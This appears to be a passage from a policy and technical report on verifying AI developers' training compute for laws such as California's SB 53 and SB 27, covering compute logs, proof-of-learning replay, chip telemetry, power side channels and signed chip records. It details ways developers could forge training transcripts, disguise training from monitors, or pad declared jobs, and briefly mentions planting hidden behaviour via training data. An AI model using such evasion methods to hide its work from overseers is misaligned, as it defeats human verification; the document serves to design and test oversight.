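An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for having no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 more favorably, as a law that trusts companies to disclose their practices and empowers government bodies to check them, though it accepts that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment. The critics have the better case on compute, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to file a compute total that anyone could check.

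In June 2026, two California lawmakers promoted a pair of bills on standards for independent assessments of AI models (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). By mid-September, the governor had signed legislation on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 with AI auditors. Such standards could make an auditor's report more trustworthy, but they don't by themselves give the auditor a right to see a developer's cluster schedule or invoices.

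For now, suing is probably California's most forceful way to get a company's records. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents, but the state must first have grounds to sue.

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of compute a developer could put into building more capable systems, and the state's Office of Emergency Services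 would review the limits every quarter.

SB 27 also uses a compute threshold, but one that is very easy to apply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. A company with that budget will almost certainly have trained such a model, and its accounts will show the spending. Nobody would need to know whether a given model used 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. The hard part would be measuring how the company divided its chips each month.

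A companion bill, AB 1, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and place evaluators inside the companies, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on both texts. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors. An auditor present during a training run can copy records as staff create them, which leaves much less opportunity to rewrite them afterwards.

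The legislature has not yet considered either bill, and Congress may block them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody had formally introduced the draft when the California bills appeared.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

SB 27's monthly reports resemble a design published three weeks earlier in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Dean and Larsen want to slow the development of more capable AI by limiting the share of each company's compute that goes into it, so they need a way for outsiders to check that share.

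The company first logs every job on its chips in one database, with the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours. For research jobs, the entry also lists the owner, the code and the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a model answering users, the entry records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will be used in training.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable. The company also estimates how much capacity stood idle, including spare chips, equipment that broke down and new equipment not yet in use. In an example from Dean and Larsen, research that improves capabilities takes 64 percent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 2 percent serves customers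 but also produces training data. Other research and safety monitoring take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle.

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its outside auditor couldn't resolve. The auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports under SB 53's existing framework and later move them into financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real penalties. They think directors would then investigate their own companies to make sure they weren't signing something untrue.

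Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from the research that supposedly doesn't improve capabilities. The company would choose them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If a mislabelled project used 10 percent of that category's compute, the chance that a sample of 30 would include it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. For a project that used 2 percent, the chance is only 45 percent, but it would rise to 91 percent if the project ran for two months and four reports covered that period. The reader would still have to recognise the project's description as false.

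The design measures how a company divides its compute, so it would need changes to give the total for one model. Its entries for research jobs don't record the model, and an auditor would have to add that field to add up a model's hours. The auditor would also have to convert H100-hours to operations, which requires the number format and utilisation for each job. But the links between jobs would be very useful for applying a compute threshold. An auditor could start from a finished model, trace it back to the jobs that generated its synthetic data or to an earlier run it was built on, and then apply whichever counting rules the law uses.

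The most valuable idea to carry over is a log that covers all the chips. A developer with an undeclared run then has to either record the run's hours under another heading, where somebody may sample them, or use chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, likewise argues that a company can get around nearly any limit on AI research by using compute that nobody monitors.

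Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version of their design could not withstand a company that is trying to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company made a significant effort to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and it would hold only if the auditor's inventory included rented chips and work that others did for the company, the logging software recorded what the chips really did, and reviewers agreed on borderline research. Outside compute and misclassified research are among the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because a company can drift into both without deliberately lying.

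Even if the 6 percent figure is right, an error of that size may be too large for checking a compute threshold. If it refers to a company's total compute, then for a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s it represents 30,000 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could complete 10^25 operations in about ten days and more than 9 × 10^25 in three months. Even an audit as accurate as its designers hope could therefore miss a whole model near the American threshold. For a company with 20,000 chips, the same percentage is 1,200 chips, which would need several years to reach 10^26. A 6 percent error would also hardly matter if the goal were to cut capabilities research from 64 percent of the compute to about 20 percent.

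Classification errors matter less for a compute threshold. A dispute over whether a project is safety research or capabilities research changes the share of the company's compute attributed to each, but if the project trained the model, its operations usually count toward the model's total either way.

### Secrets, auditors and whistleblowers

The records that would convince an auditor are also the ones competitors would most want to see. A configuration file reveals the model's size and design, and the intermediate copies saved during training are nearly the model itself. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers keep detailed records private and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers, but it also lets the provider decide what is suspicious.

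To show that a model's training compute is below a threshold, an auditor could examine all the records and publish only that it had reconciled the chip-hours and found the total below 10^26 operations. The public wouldn't need to know the model's size. A rival government wouldn't accept such a statement so easily, since it would also have to trust the auditor.

Promises to customers can also limit the audit, because some businesses pay for a service that keeps no copy of their text. Dean and Larsen's log would record the number of tokens for this work but not the text, so the auditor couldn't read a sample to confirm that the work came from real customers. Billing records help, because an outside customer pays for the service.

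Whoever pays the auditor has some influence over the result. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and hires its own auditor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports Becker as saying that the cost of SB 27's independent evaluation is still being worked out. Only about five companies are in scope, so an evaluator that lost one client could lose a fifth of its market. A state-funded evaluator would avoid that dependence but would have to compete with the developers for staff who understand large clusters. Evaluators stationed inside a company would learn more than visitors do, but working every day with the people they assess could weaken their independence. Rotating them and having the regulator assign them would reduce that risk.

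An employee might reveal a training run that no document records. Hiding a large run takes the cooperation, or at least the silence, of the people who manage the chips, pay the bills and train the models. The AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. SB 53 itself protects employees who report risks or violations only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. In the worked example, the person most likely to know that the final model was developed from the "abandoned" run is an engineer on the training team, who might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

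## Experiments on checking a claimed training run

An auditor who doubts a developer's records can repeat part of the training. This requires the developer to keep a training transcript: the code, the order of the data, the settings and the copies of the model saved during training. The auditor loads one saved copy, runs the recorded steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Researchers call this replay and have been testing it since 2021. Replay can only check a run that the developer declared, so other researchers have tried to tell from power use or chip readings whether a chip is training a model. Both methods have worked in the laboratory, but only on runs thousands of times smaller than those the laws address.

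### How replay works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the basic procedure. They weren't thinking of regulators. They wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model someone else had stolen, or to check work it had farmed out to other people's computers. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and logs the settings and the examples used in each step.
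2. The developer encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. If the data are private, the transcript contains only hashes, which are short codes that would change if the data changed. The developer hands over the data later, on request.
3. The verifier checks the starting point. Parameters that began as random numbers should follow a known statistical distribution, and parameters taken from an earlier model need a transcript of their own.
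4. The verifier picks some of the segments between saved copies.
5. The verifier re-runs each chosen segment and measures how far the result is from the developer's saved copy. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the transcript fails.

Without the third step, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and pass off the stolen parameters as a lucky start.

A verifier that has replayed a segment also knows how many operations that segment took. If the other segments are genuine too, multiplying that count by the total number of segments gives the compute for the whole run.

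This is expensive for a large model. In the earlier example of a developer that declared 8 × 10^25 operations, pre-training has 150 segments of 4.8 × 10^23 operations each. Replaying one segment takes about 350,000 H100-hours, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips, and costs about $700,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Storage is a smaller problem. At ten bytes per parameter, which leaves room for the running averages that the software needs to resume training, a copy of a 500-billion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes, and all 150 copies take up 750 terabytes.

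The verifier therefore has to sample. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one false segment.

| Segments replayed, out of 150 | Share of pre-training repeated | Chance of a hit if 1 is false | Chance of a hit if 15 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 7% | 66% |
| 30 | 20% | 20% | 97% |
| 75 | 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

If a developer put 2 × 10^25 unrecorded operations into a single segment, a small random sample would probably miss it. But the parameters would probably move unusually far in that segment, which the verifier can detect with little compute by comparing the saved copies. Jia and colleagues have the verifier replay the segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data, because changes in honest training tend to be small.

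### Why an honest replay can fail

Chips store only a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

An auditor can't simply compare outputs, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), because a correct re-run may not match the original. One cause is that a graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several others. Some hardware rounds once when it multiplies and adds, and some rounds twice. Apple's chips treat the very smallest numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them. The same random seed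 also produces different random numbers on different chips.

In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so these small differences build up. The verifier therefore has to allow a tolerance, which must be larger if the saved copies are further apart. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it at the average size of a few training updates. The tolerance must be larger than the differences between honest replays, and much smaller than the distance between two models trained from the same recipe with different random choices.

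Nobody knows how to choose the best tolerance within that range. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which several of the method's inventors helped to write, attributes this to the lack of a good theory of how noise affects training. The verifier rejects honest developers if the tolerance is too tight and accepts forgeries if it is too loose.

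### Forged transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon described a forgery that took less, by making neighbouring saved copies of the model so similar that their differences fell within the verifier's tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that this worked only with settings a competent verifier would avoid. In one case, the tolerance let the model differ by 10 percent after 100 steps, and the forgery failed once they reduced this to 1 percent after 10 steps.

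Fang and colleagues' own forgeries worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. One weakness was the rule that the verifier replays the segments with the largest changes, since a forger who knows the rule can control which segments the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. The experiments used small image classifiers. One of their examples, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 parameters.

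The scheme was designed to catch a thief who claims more training than he did, but a developer near a compute threshold would want to claim less. The developer has already paid for the real run, so it wouldn't be deterred by a forgery that cost as much as honest training. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a false transcript can pass regardless of what it costs to make, and the 2022 results suggest that it could.

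Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, changed the aim from proving that training took place to proving which data went into the model. They call this a proof-of-training-data and suggest it could also verify the amount of compute. They added two checks. First, the developer commits to the run's random seed in advance, so it can't search for a convenient one afterwards. Second, the verifier tests whether a saved copy of the model does better on the data it supposedly just trained on, since models briefly do better on examples they have just seen. If the copy shows no such improvement, the transcript is suspect. In their experiments, these and other checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

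Donaghy and colleagues object that such checks are only probabilistic and could miss the few examples needed to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. That is a serious flaw for detecting sabotage, but it hardly matters for counting compute, because adding 2 × 10^25 operations in the example above would take nearly 7 trillion tokens of extra data.

### Removing the tolerance

Two experiments from 2026 avoid the problem of tolerances by making replay exact. Their software makes the chips do arithmetic in a fixed order, so an honest replay matches the original to the last bit.

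*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) did this for fine-tuning, in a setting where a customer checks a company it has hired. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The company records a hash for every step and seals all the records when training ends. The auditor chooses steps at random only after that, so the company can't tailor its records to the choice.

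In the main test, researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, saved a copy every five steps, and planted three faults. The auditor's program drew ten steps to check, accepted seven, and rejected the eighth because the record gave an update of zero while the replay gave 0.085. That audit didn't reach the other two faults, but separate checks caught both, and an honest run passed. Across models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

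The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, even though it stopped at the first false record. To check one step, the auditor has to start from the last saved copy and replay everything in between, and sometimes the segment before that as well. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by checking steps with unusual readings more often. On a smaller model, this cut the audit time by 49 percent when the fault was a learning rate four times too high at five steps. When the fault was skipped updates, which looked ordinary, the audit took 38 percent longer. These comparisons relied on knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

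Exact arithmetic slowed the training itself. With record-keeping included, the 7-billion-parameter model took 13 percent longer to train on texts of 512 tokens and 50 percent longer on texts of 2,048. The auditor also needed the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed the need for matching hardware. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 27.8 days. They published the data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps, and anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. A single machine does the work of all 48 chips in turn and adds up the results in the same order as the cluster. At the speed of the original chips, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for all 80,957.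 The team therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

The run took about five times as much machine time as ordinary training. Utilisation was around 5 percent, compared with 27 percent for standard software on the same machines. The run used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic to limit the extra time, and the finished model predicted text noticeably worse than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

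For the 100,000-chip cluster that reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days, a 50 percent slowdown would extend the run to about six weeks. A fivefold slowdown would extend it to nearly five months, which no leading developer is likely to accept voluntarily. A regulator that can rent the same chips as the developer doesn't need the developer to accept a fivefold slowdown, but a rival government might, because export rules can prevent the two sides from owning the same hardware.

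### What a valid transcript says about compute

A passing transcript is good evidence for the operations in the segments the verifier replayed. Xia and colleagues say that a pass doesn't establish the whole training history or how much compute the developer used. The developer could have done more training before the transcript starts, in segments nobody checked, or after the last saved copy.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to license training data, describes the risk that a developer could train first on data it had collected privately, then on the declared data, and show only the second part. The statistical test of the starting parameters should detect this. If the seed committed in advance also generates the starting parameters, the verifier can recreate them exactly.

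To check for later training, the verifier can compare the last saved copy with the model the company is running. This requires access to the running model, and the verifier has to repeat the check whenever the company updates the model.

A complete and exact replay from a recreated random start would be much stronger evidence than a sample. It would prove that the recorded steps are enough to produce the model, ruling out hidden training of its parameters. However, it would take as much compute as the original run.

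Even then, the total could fall short of the one the law counts, because the transcript doesn't cover the compute used to produce the training data. In the earlier example of synthetic data, the developer used 8 × 10^24 operations to generate text and 2.4 × 10^24 to train on it. Replay would confirm only the second figure, which is less than a quarter of the total under European rules. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if the transcript omits attempts that were generated but rejected for training.

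### Telling training from other work

A verifier can check work that no transcript covers by using readings that the chips already produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None of these reveals the model or its data. The paper uses a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to classify whether the chip was training a model.

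The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight chips working together. Training made up 867 of the runs, so always answering "training" would have been right for 62 percent of them. The random forest correctly classified 98.2 percent of half-minute readings from runs it had not been trained on. It recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else as training. On types of chip it had not been trained on, it was right at least 99 percent of the time as long as nobody had disguised the work. Accuracy fell, in some cases by a lot, when the operator disguised training by a method missing from the program's training data.

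When training is rare, a program that is 98.2 percent accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a compute provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the program is equally accurate for both kinds. It correctly flags 98 training jobs and wrongly flags 178 of the other 9,900, so about 65 percent of its alarms are false. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there are 303 false alarms, which make up 75 percent of the total.

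Testing the same job again is of limited help, because a job that resembles training for half a minute will probably resemble it for the next half-minute too. Ignoring small jobs, which can't reach a compute threshold, helps more. If half of the provider's 100 largest jobs are training, the same program raises 49 correct alarms and about one false alarm.

### Whose readings

The value of the readings depends on who could have altered them. A cloud provider can collect them from below the customer's software, where the customer can't change them. But a developer that owns its chips also controls the software that reads them. It could report invented numbers, or replay readings recorded from a chip answering users while the real chip trains a model. A better classifier can't fix the replay problem, because the replayed readings really did come from a chip answering users. Rahman and Tajdari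 accept that their result holds against such an operator only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings.

The verifier can instead take its own measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and sampled the current's magnetic field ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. Using these recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data.

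Training was easiest to recognise by the parameter update at the end of each step. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's current drops briefly. To hide this drop from an outside probe, an operator has to change the computation itself, not just edit a file, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. However, inspectors need physical access to the chips, and such signals can leak secrets such as a model's architecture, which other researchers have worked out from magnetic readings.

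Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the program no examples of training. The verifier records the work the operator has declared, such as answering users or sitting idle, and the program raises an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests a similar approach, also on a single chip.

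The monitor depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost constantly on an idle chip, so a verifier would at least notice the problem. In another version, the program didn't learn from idle time, but Kimpson used it to set the alarm level. That monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Training done while the verifier makes the recording can also make the monitor miss later training without any sign of a fault. A verifier can guard against some of these failures by running known training on the chip from time to time and checking that the alarm goes off.

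### From the kind of work to the amount

Knowing that a chip is training doesn't give the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether electricity use can limit that number. The total energy is

E = (r₁ × C₁) + (r₂ × C₂) + E₀

where C₁ and C₂ are the declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each operation takes, and E₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. The verifier's meter shows only E.

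However, r₁ varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied. Suppose a developer declares 100 units of work, each of which could legitimately take between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 120 units of energy. If the declared work took only 80, the remaining 40 could power 80 units of hidden work that took 0.5 each, provided the chips had time to do it.

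Using measurements from A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but they found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

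The meter is far more useful if the verifier can replay the declared work under the same conditions and measure its energy use. The limit then falls to 5.9 percent at best. At top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in three months, and 5.9 percent of that is still 4.6 × 10^25, more than four times the European threshold.

### The distance to the largest runs

Training OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 operations, by the formula of six operations per parameter per token. The European threshold is 2,600 times higher, and the American one is 26,000 times higher. Training Grok 4 took about 130,000 times as many operations as OPEN-1B, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26.

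Some of what made OPEN-1B work should carry over to larger runs. Its data order doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a developer can replace broken machines without spoiling the transcript. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the repeated steps allowed the team to check each restart against the earlier record. The slowdown from combining results from different machines in a fixed order is more worrying. Combining them this way took 13 percent longer than usual on two machines and three and a half times as long on six, partly because the method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 12,500 such machines. The audit covered only pre-training, so it didn't test replay on reinforcement learning.

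The classification experiments are further from real conditions. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson also used one, running a model with 168 million parameters. If 10,000 chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day.

A large training run may be easier to spot from further away, because thousands of chips compute and then exchange results together, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole simulated data centre. Using five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

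## Signed chip records and showing that no run was left out

Replay can check only the runs that a developer declares. To show that the developer left none out, a verifier has to account for every chip the developer could have used. It could have each chip sign a record of its work, or compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time, which is called whole-capacity accounting. Both methods cover only the chips that the verifier knows about, so inspectors also have to make sure there are no others.

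### How a chip could sign its own record

A digital signature relies on a secret number called a private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public number. Nvidia's H100 already contains its own private key. A chip with such a key could sign a statement that it performed, say, 1.4 × 10^18 operations for job 77 between noon and one o'clock, and nobody could change the figure later without invalidating the signature.

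The signature proves which chip produced the record, but the record's accuracy depends on the software that does the counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. In this design, the developer labels each job as training or inference and states which parts of the chip's memory will hold the model's parameters and data. The system software compares these declarations with the code and data passing through the chip, then signs a certificate for the job. Inspecting only the job's output file wouldn't be enough, because a developer could disguise a model's parameters as something harmless, such as the results of a weather simulation. Nobody has yet worked out how to make the comparison reliable when the developer is trying to defeat it.

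Each chip in a cluster holds part of the model, so one certificate covers only a small part of a large run. The verifier has to add up the certificates from every chip that worked on the job, plus those from any earlier job whose parameters the run started from. Leaving out a chip lowers the total. If 4,000 of a developer's 40,000 chips ran without the logging software, a run of 10^26 operations would appear in the records as 9 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips check one another's certificates before working together, or that the cluster's controlling processor list every chip in the signed record.

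A developer could also let its chips sign accurate certificates and then delete the ones it wants to hide. To guard against this, each chip could number its certificates with a counter that only goes up. An inspector who finds numbers 1 to 40 and 43 to 60 would know that two are missing. Alternatively, the chip could slow itself down unless the verifier regularly confirms receipt of the latest certificate.

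To apply a compute threshold, the verifier needs the number of operations, the list of chips and the links between jobs. It doesn't need the parameters or the training data, because a hash is enough to show later that two jobs used the same model. A competitor could still learn quite a lot about a company's plans from the totals for each job, so the verifier would have to keep them confidential.

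### What exists and what is still a design

Signed records are one of several ways to get trustworthy evidence from a chip. The costs and times in the table come from Baker and colleagues and from two works by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the field, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, 2026) describes a single design.

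| Method | What exists | What is still a design | Stated cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed counters and certificates | Keys and counters in some chips; an open-source tool that issues limited certificates | Certificates that a hostile owner can neither fake nor leave out | None given |
| Confidential computing | Commercial versions and a pilot | A version that is secure against a state holding the chips | $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s if their security proves inadequate |
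| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Early research | A guard processor in a sealed box beside each chip | One to two years to develop, about another year to produce and fit |
| Network observation | Commercial taps | Taps that rivals can rely on, and software to interpret the traffic | Target of under 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1 percent |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a text correctly | Proofs of a large training run | 803 seconds on one A100 for 2,048 tokens |

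A signed counter is the simplest of these. The chip counts its operations and signs the total every hour, which is almost exactly what a verifier needs to check a compute threshold. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who trusted such counters would not need power meters or other outside sensors. A plain count also includes operations that the chip repeated to save memory and those spent answering users, so somebody still has to sort the operations by job.

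Confidential computing uses the chip's keys to keep the work private. The chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data that only that program can unlock, and signs the result. A developer could feed in its training transcript and reveal only the total number of operations, or only whether it exceeds 10^26. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have released or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology by running confidential safety tests with Anthropic. However, a developer can use as much time and as many tools as it wants to attack its own chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind.

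The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees leaves the AI chip as it is and adds a second, simpler processor next to it. A sealed box encloses both and destroys the AI chip if anyone tampers with it. The guard processor can count operations, save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the declared jobs, and control which other chips it exchanges data with. Its signed output would record what the chip did. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be faster than redesigning AI chips, because the guard can be much slower than the chip beside it and technicians can fit it to chips already in use. In November 2024, they estimated that it would take two to three years with serious funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 research grants for the idea.

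Network taps observe a run from further away, by copying the data passing between machines, as telephone companies and stock exchanges already do. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so a tap between them would pick up the run. But the fastest links carry terabytes per second, and storing everything from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk within seconds. Cankaya avoids most of this data by putting taps at the outer edge of a group of chips, where traffic is much lighter. The tap sends the verifier only hashes, and the developer keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to feed the matching data into isolated computers on its own site. These computers re-run the work and release little more than a verdict.

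Cankaya's design suits chips that answer users, because the questions and answers cross the edge. A training run keeps most of its traffic inside, so monitoring one would require either drawing the edge around the entire cluster or having the taps read the fast links after all. Cankaya's cost figure is a design requirement, not a supplier's price.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, the developer could prove that its secret parameters came from a stated number of training steps, without any inspector or trusted chip having to handle them. The obstacle is the extra computation needed to produce the proof. Cankaya's main example is zkLLM, which produced the 803-second proof in the table. The calculation it proved takes about 5.3 × 10^13 operations, and an A100 at top speed could do about 4,700 times as many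 in 803 seconds. If proving training had the same overhead, a full proof of a 10^26-operation run would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 150 years.

Sampling would reduce this greatly, and the work needed for a zkLLM proof grows more slowly than the model. But the systems Cankaya describes prove only inference, and they use whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips use. Even with a perfect proof of one run, the verifier would learn nothing about chips that weren't used in that run.

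### Adding up a whole site

Suppose a site can perform 10^27 operations in three months, roughly the capacity of 320,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. The operator declares jobs totalling 9.5 × 10^26 operations and proves that every job took place. The other 5 percent of the capacity may have been idle or gone into a hidden run of 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the European threshold but half of California's, so the audit rules out a hidden new model large enough to fall under California's law, but not one large enough to fall under the European law.

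The precision that a verifier needs depends on the size of the site:

| Operations the site could perform | Unexplained share with room for a 10^25 run | Unexplained share with room for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10% | 100% |
| 10^27 | 1% | 10% |
| 10^28 | 0.1% | 1% |

Even the Californian result holds only if the operator trained the model from scratch within those three months. The operator could instead use the hidden 5 × 10^25 operations to continue training a model declared at 6 × 10^25, bringing its total to 1.1 × 10^26. It could also continue the same hidden run into the next quarter by leaving another 5 percent unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as halving each check's limits, because small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one.

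The verifier also has to establish that the site could perform 10^27 operations. At the chips' top speed, the estimated capacity would be 2.5 × 10^27, and an honest operator would seem to be hiding more than 1.5 × 10^27. The verifier therefore has to assume a realistic utilisation, but the operator may exceed it. At 44 percent utilisation instead of 40, the site could perform 1.1 × 10^27 operations. That would leave 1.5 × 10^26 after the declared jobs, three times as much as before and over the American threshold.

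To guard against this, the verifier can assume that the operator ran its declared jobs about as efficiently as anyone could. Baker and colleagues calculate how many chip-hours the declared work explains as

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

If the verifier assumes high utilisation, it is hard for an operator to hide a run by using its chips more efficiently than expected, but the assumption penalises honest operators with slower software. If the verifier assumes 50 percent and the site ran at 40 percent, the 9.5 × 10^26 declared operations account for only 528 million of the site's 691 million chip-hours. The operator must then explain the other 163 million, even though most of them went into declared work.

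Baker and colleagues offer two alternatives based on physical measurements. In the first, the verifier estimates operations from power use and limits how many extra operations the chips may perform per operation the model needs. This would restrict the common practice of repeating operations to save memory, and estimates in the power-meter experiments had large errors unless the verifier could also replay the work. In the second, the verifier learns the detailed power pattern of each declared job and counts only the hours that match one. An operator might then try to do the job in less time while imitating its usual pattern, and nobody has tested how hard that is.

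A developer near a threshold usually wants to understate a run, but whole-capacity accounting also gives a developer with a hidden run a reason to overstate its other jobs, so that they appear to use up the capacity. It could report the same job twice, pad a program with calculations that the chips never performed, or claim to have computed answers that it retrieved from storage. Checks for duplicates should catch repeated jobs, but Baker and colleagues consider padded programs the hardest to detect.

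### Inspecting a sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a large language model of the time, proposes that chips save evidence at random moments and that inspectors check a sample of the chips for it. This scheme doesn't require a site's accounts to balance. About once every ten days, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it that the owner can't alter. The timing has to be unpredictable because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before the copy was made.

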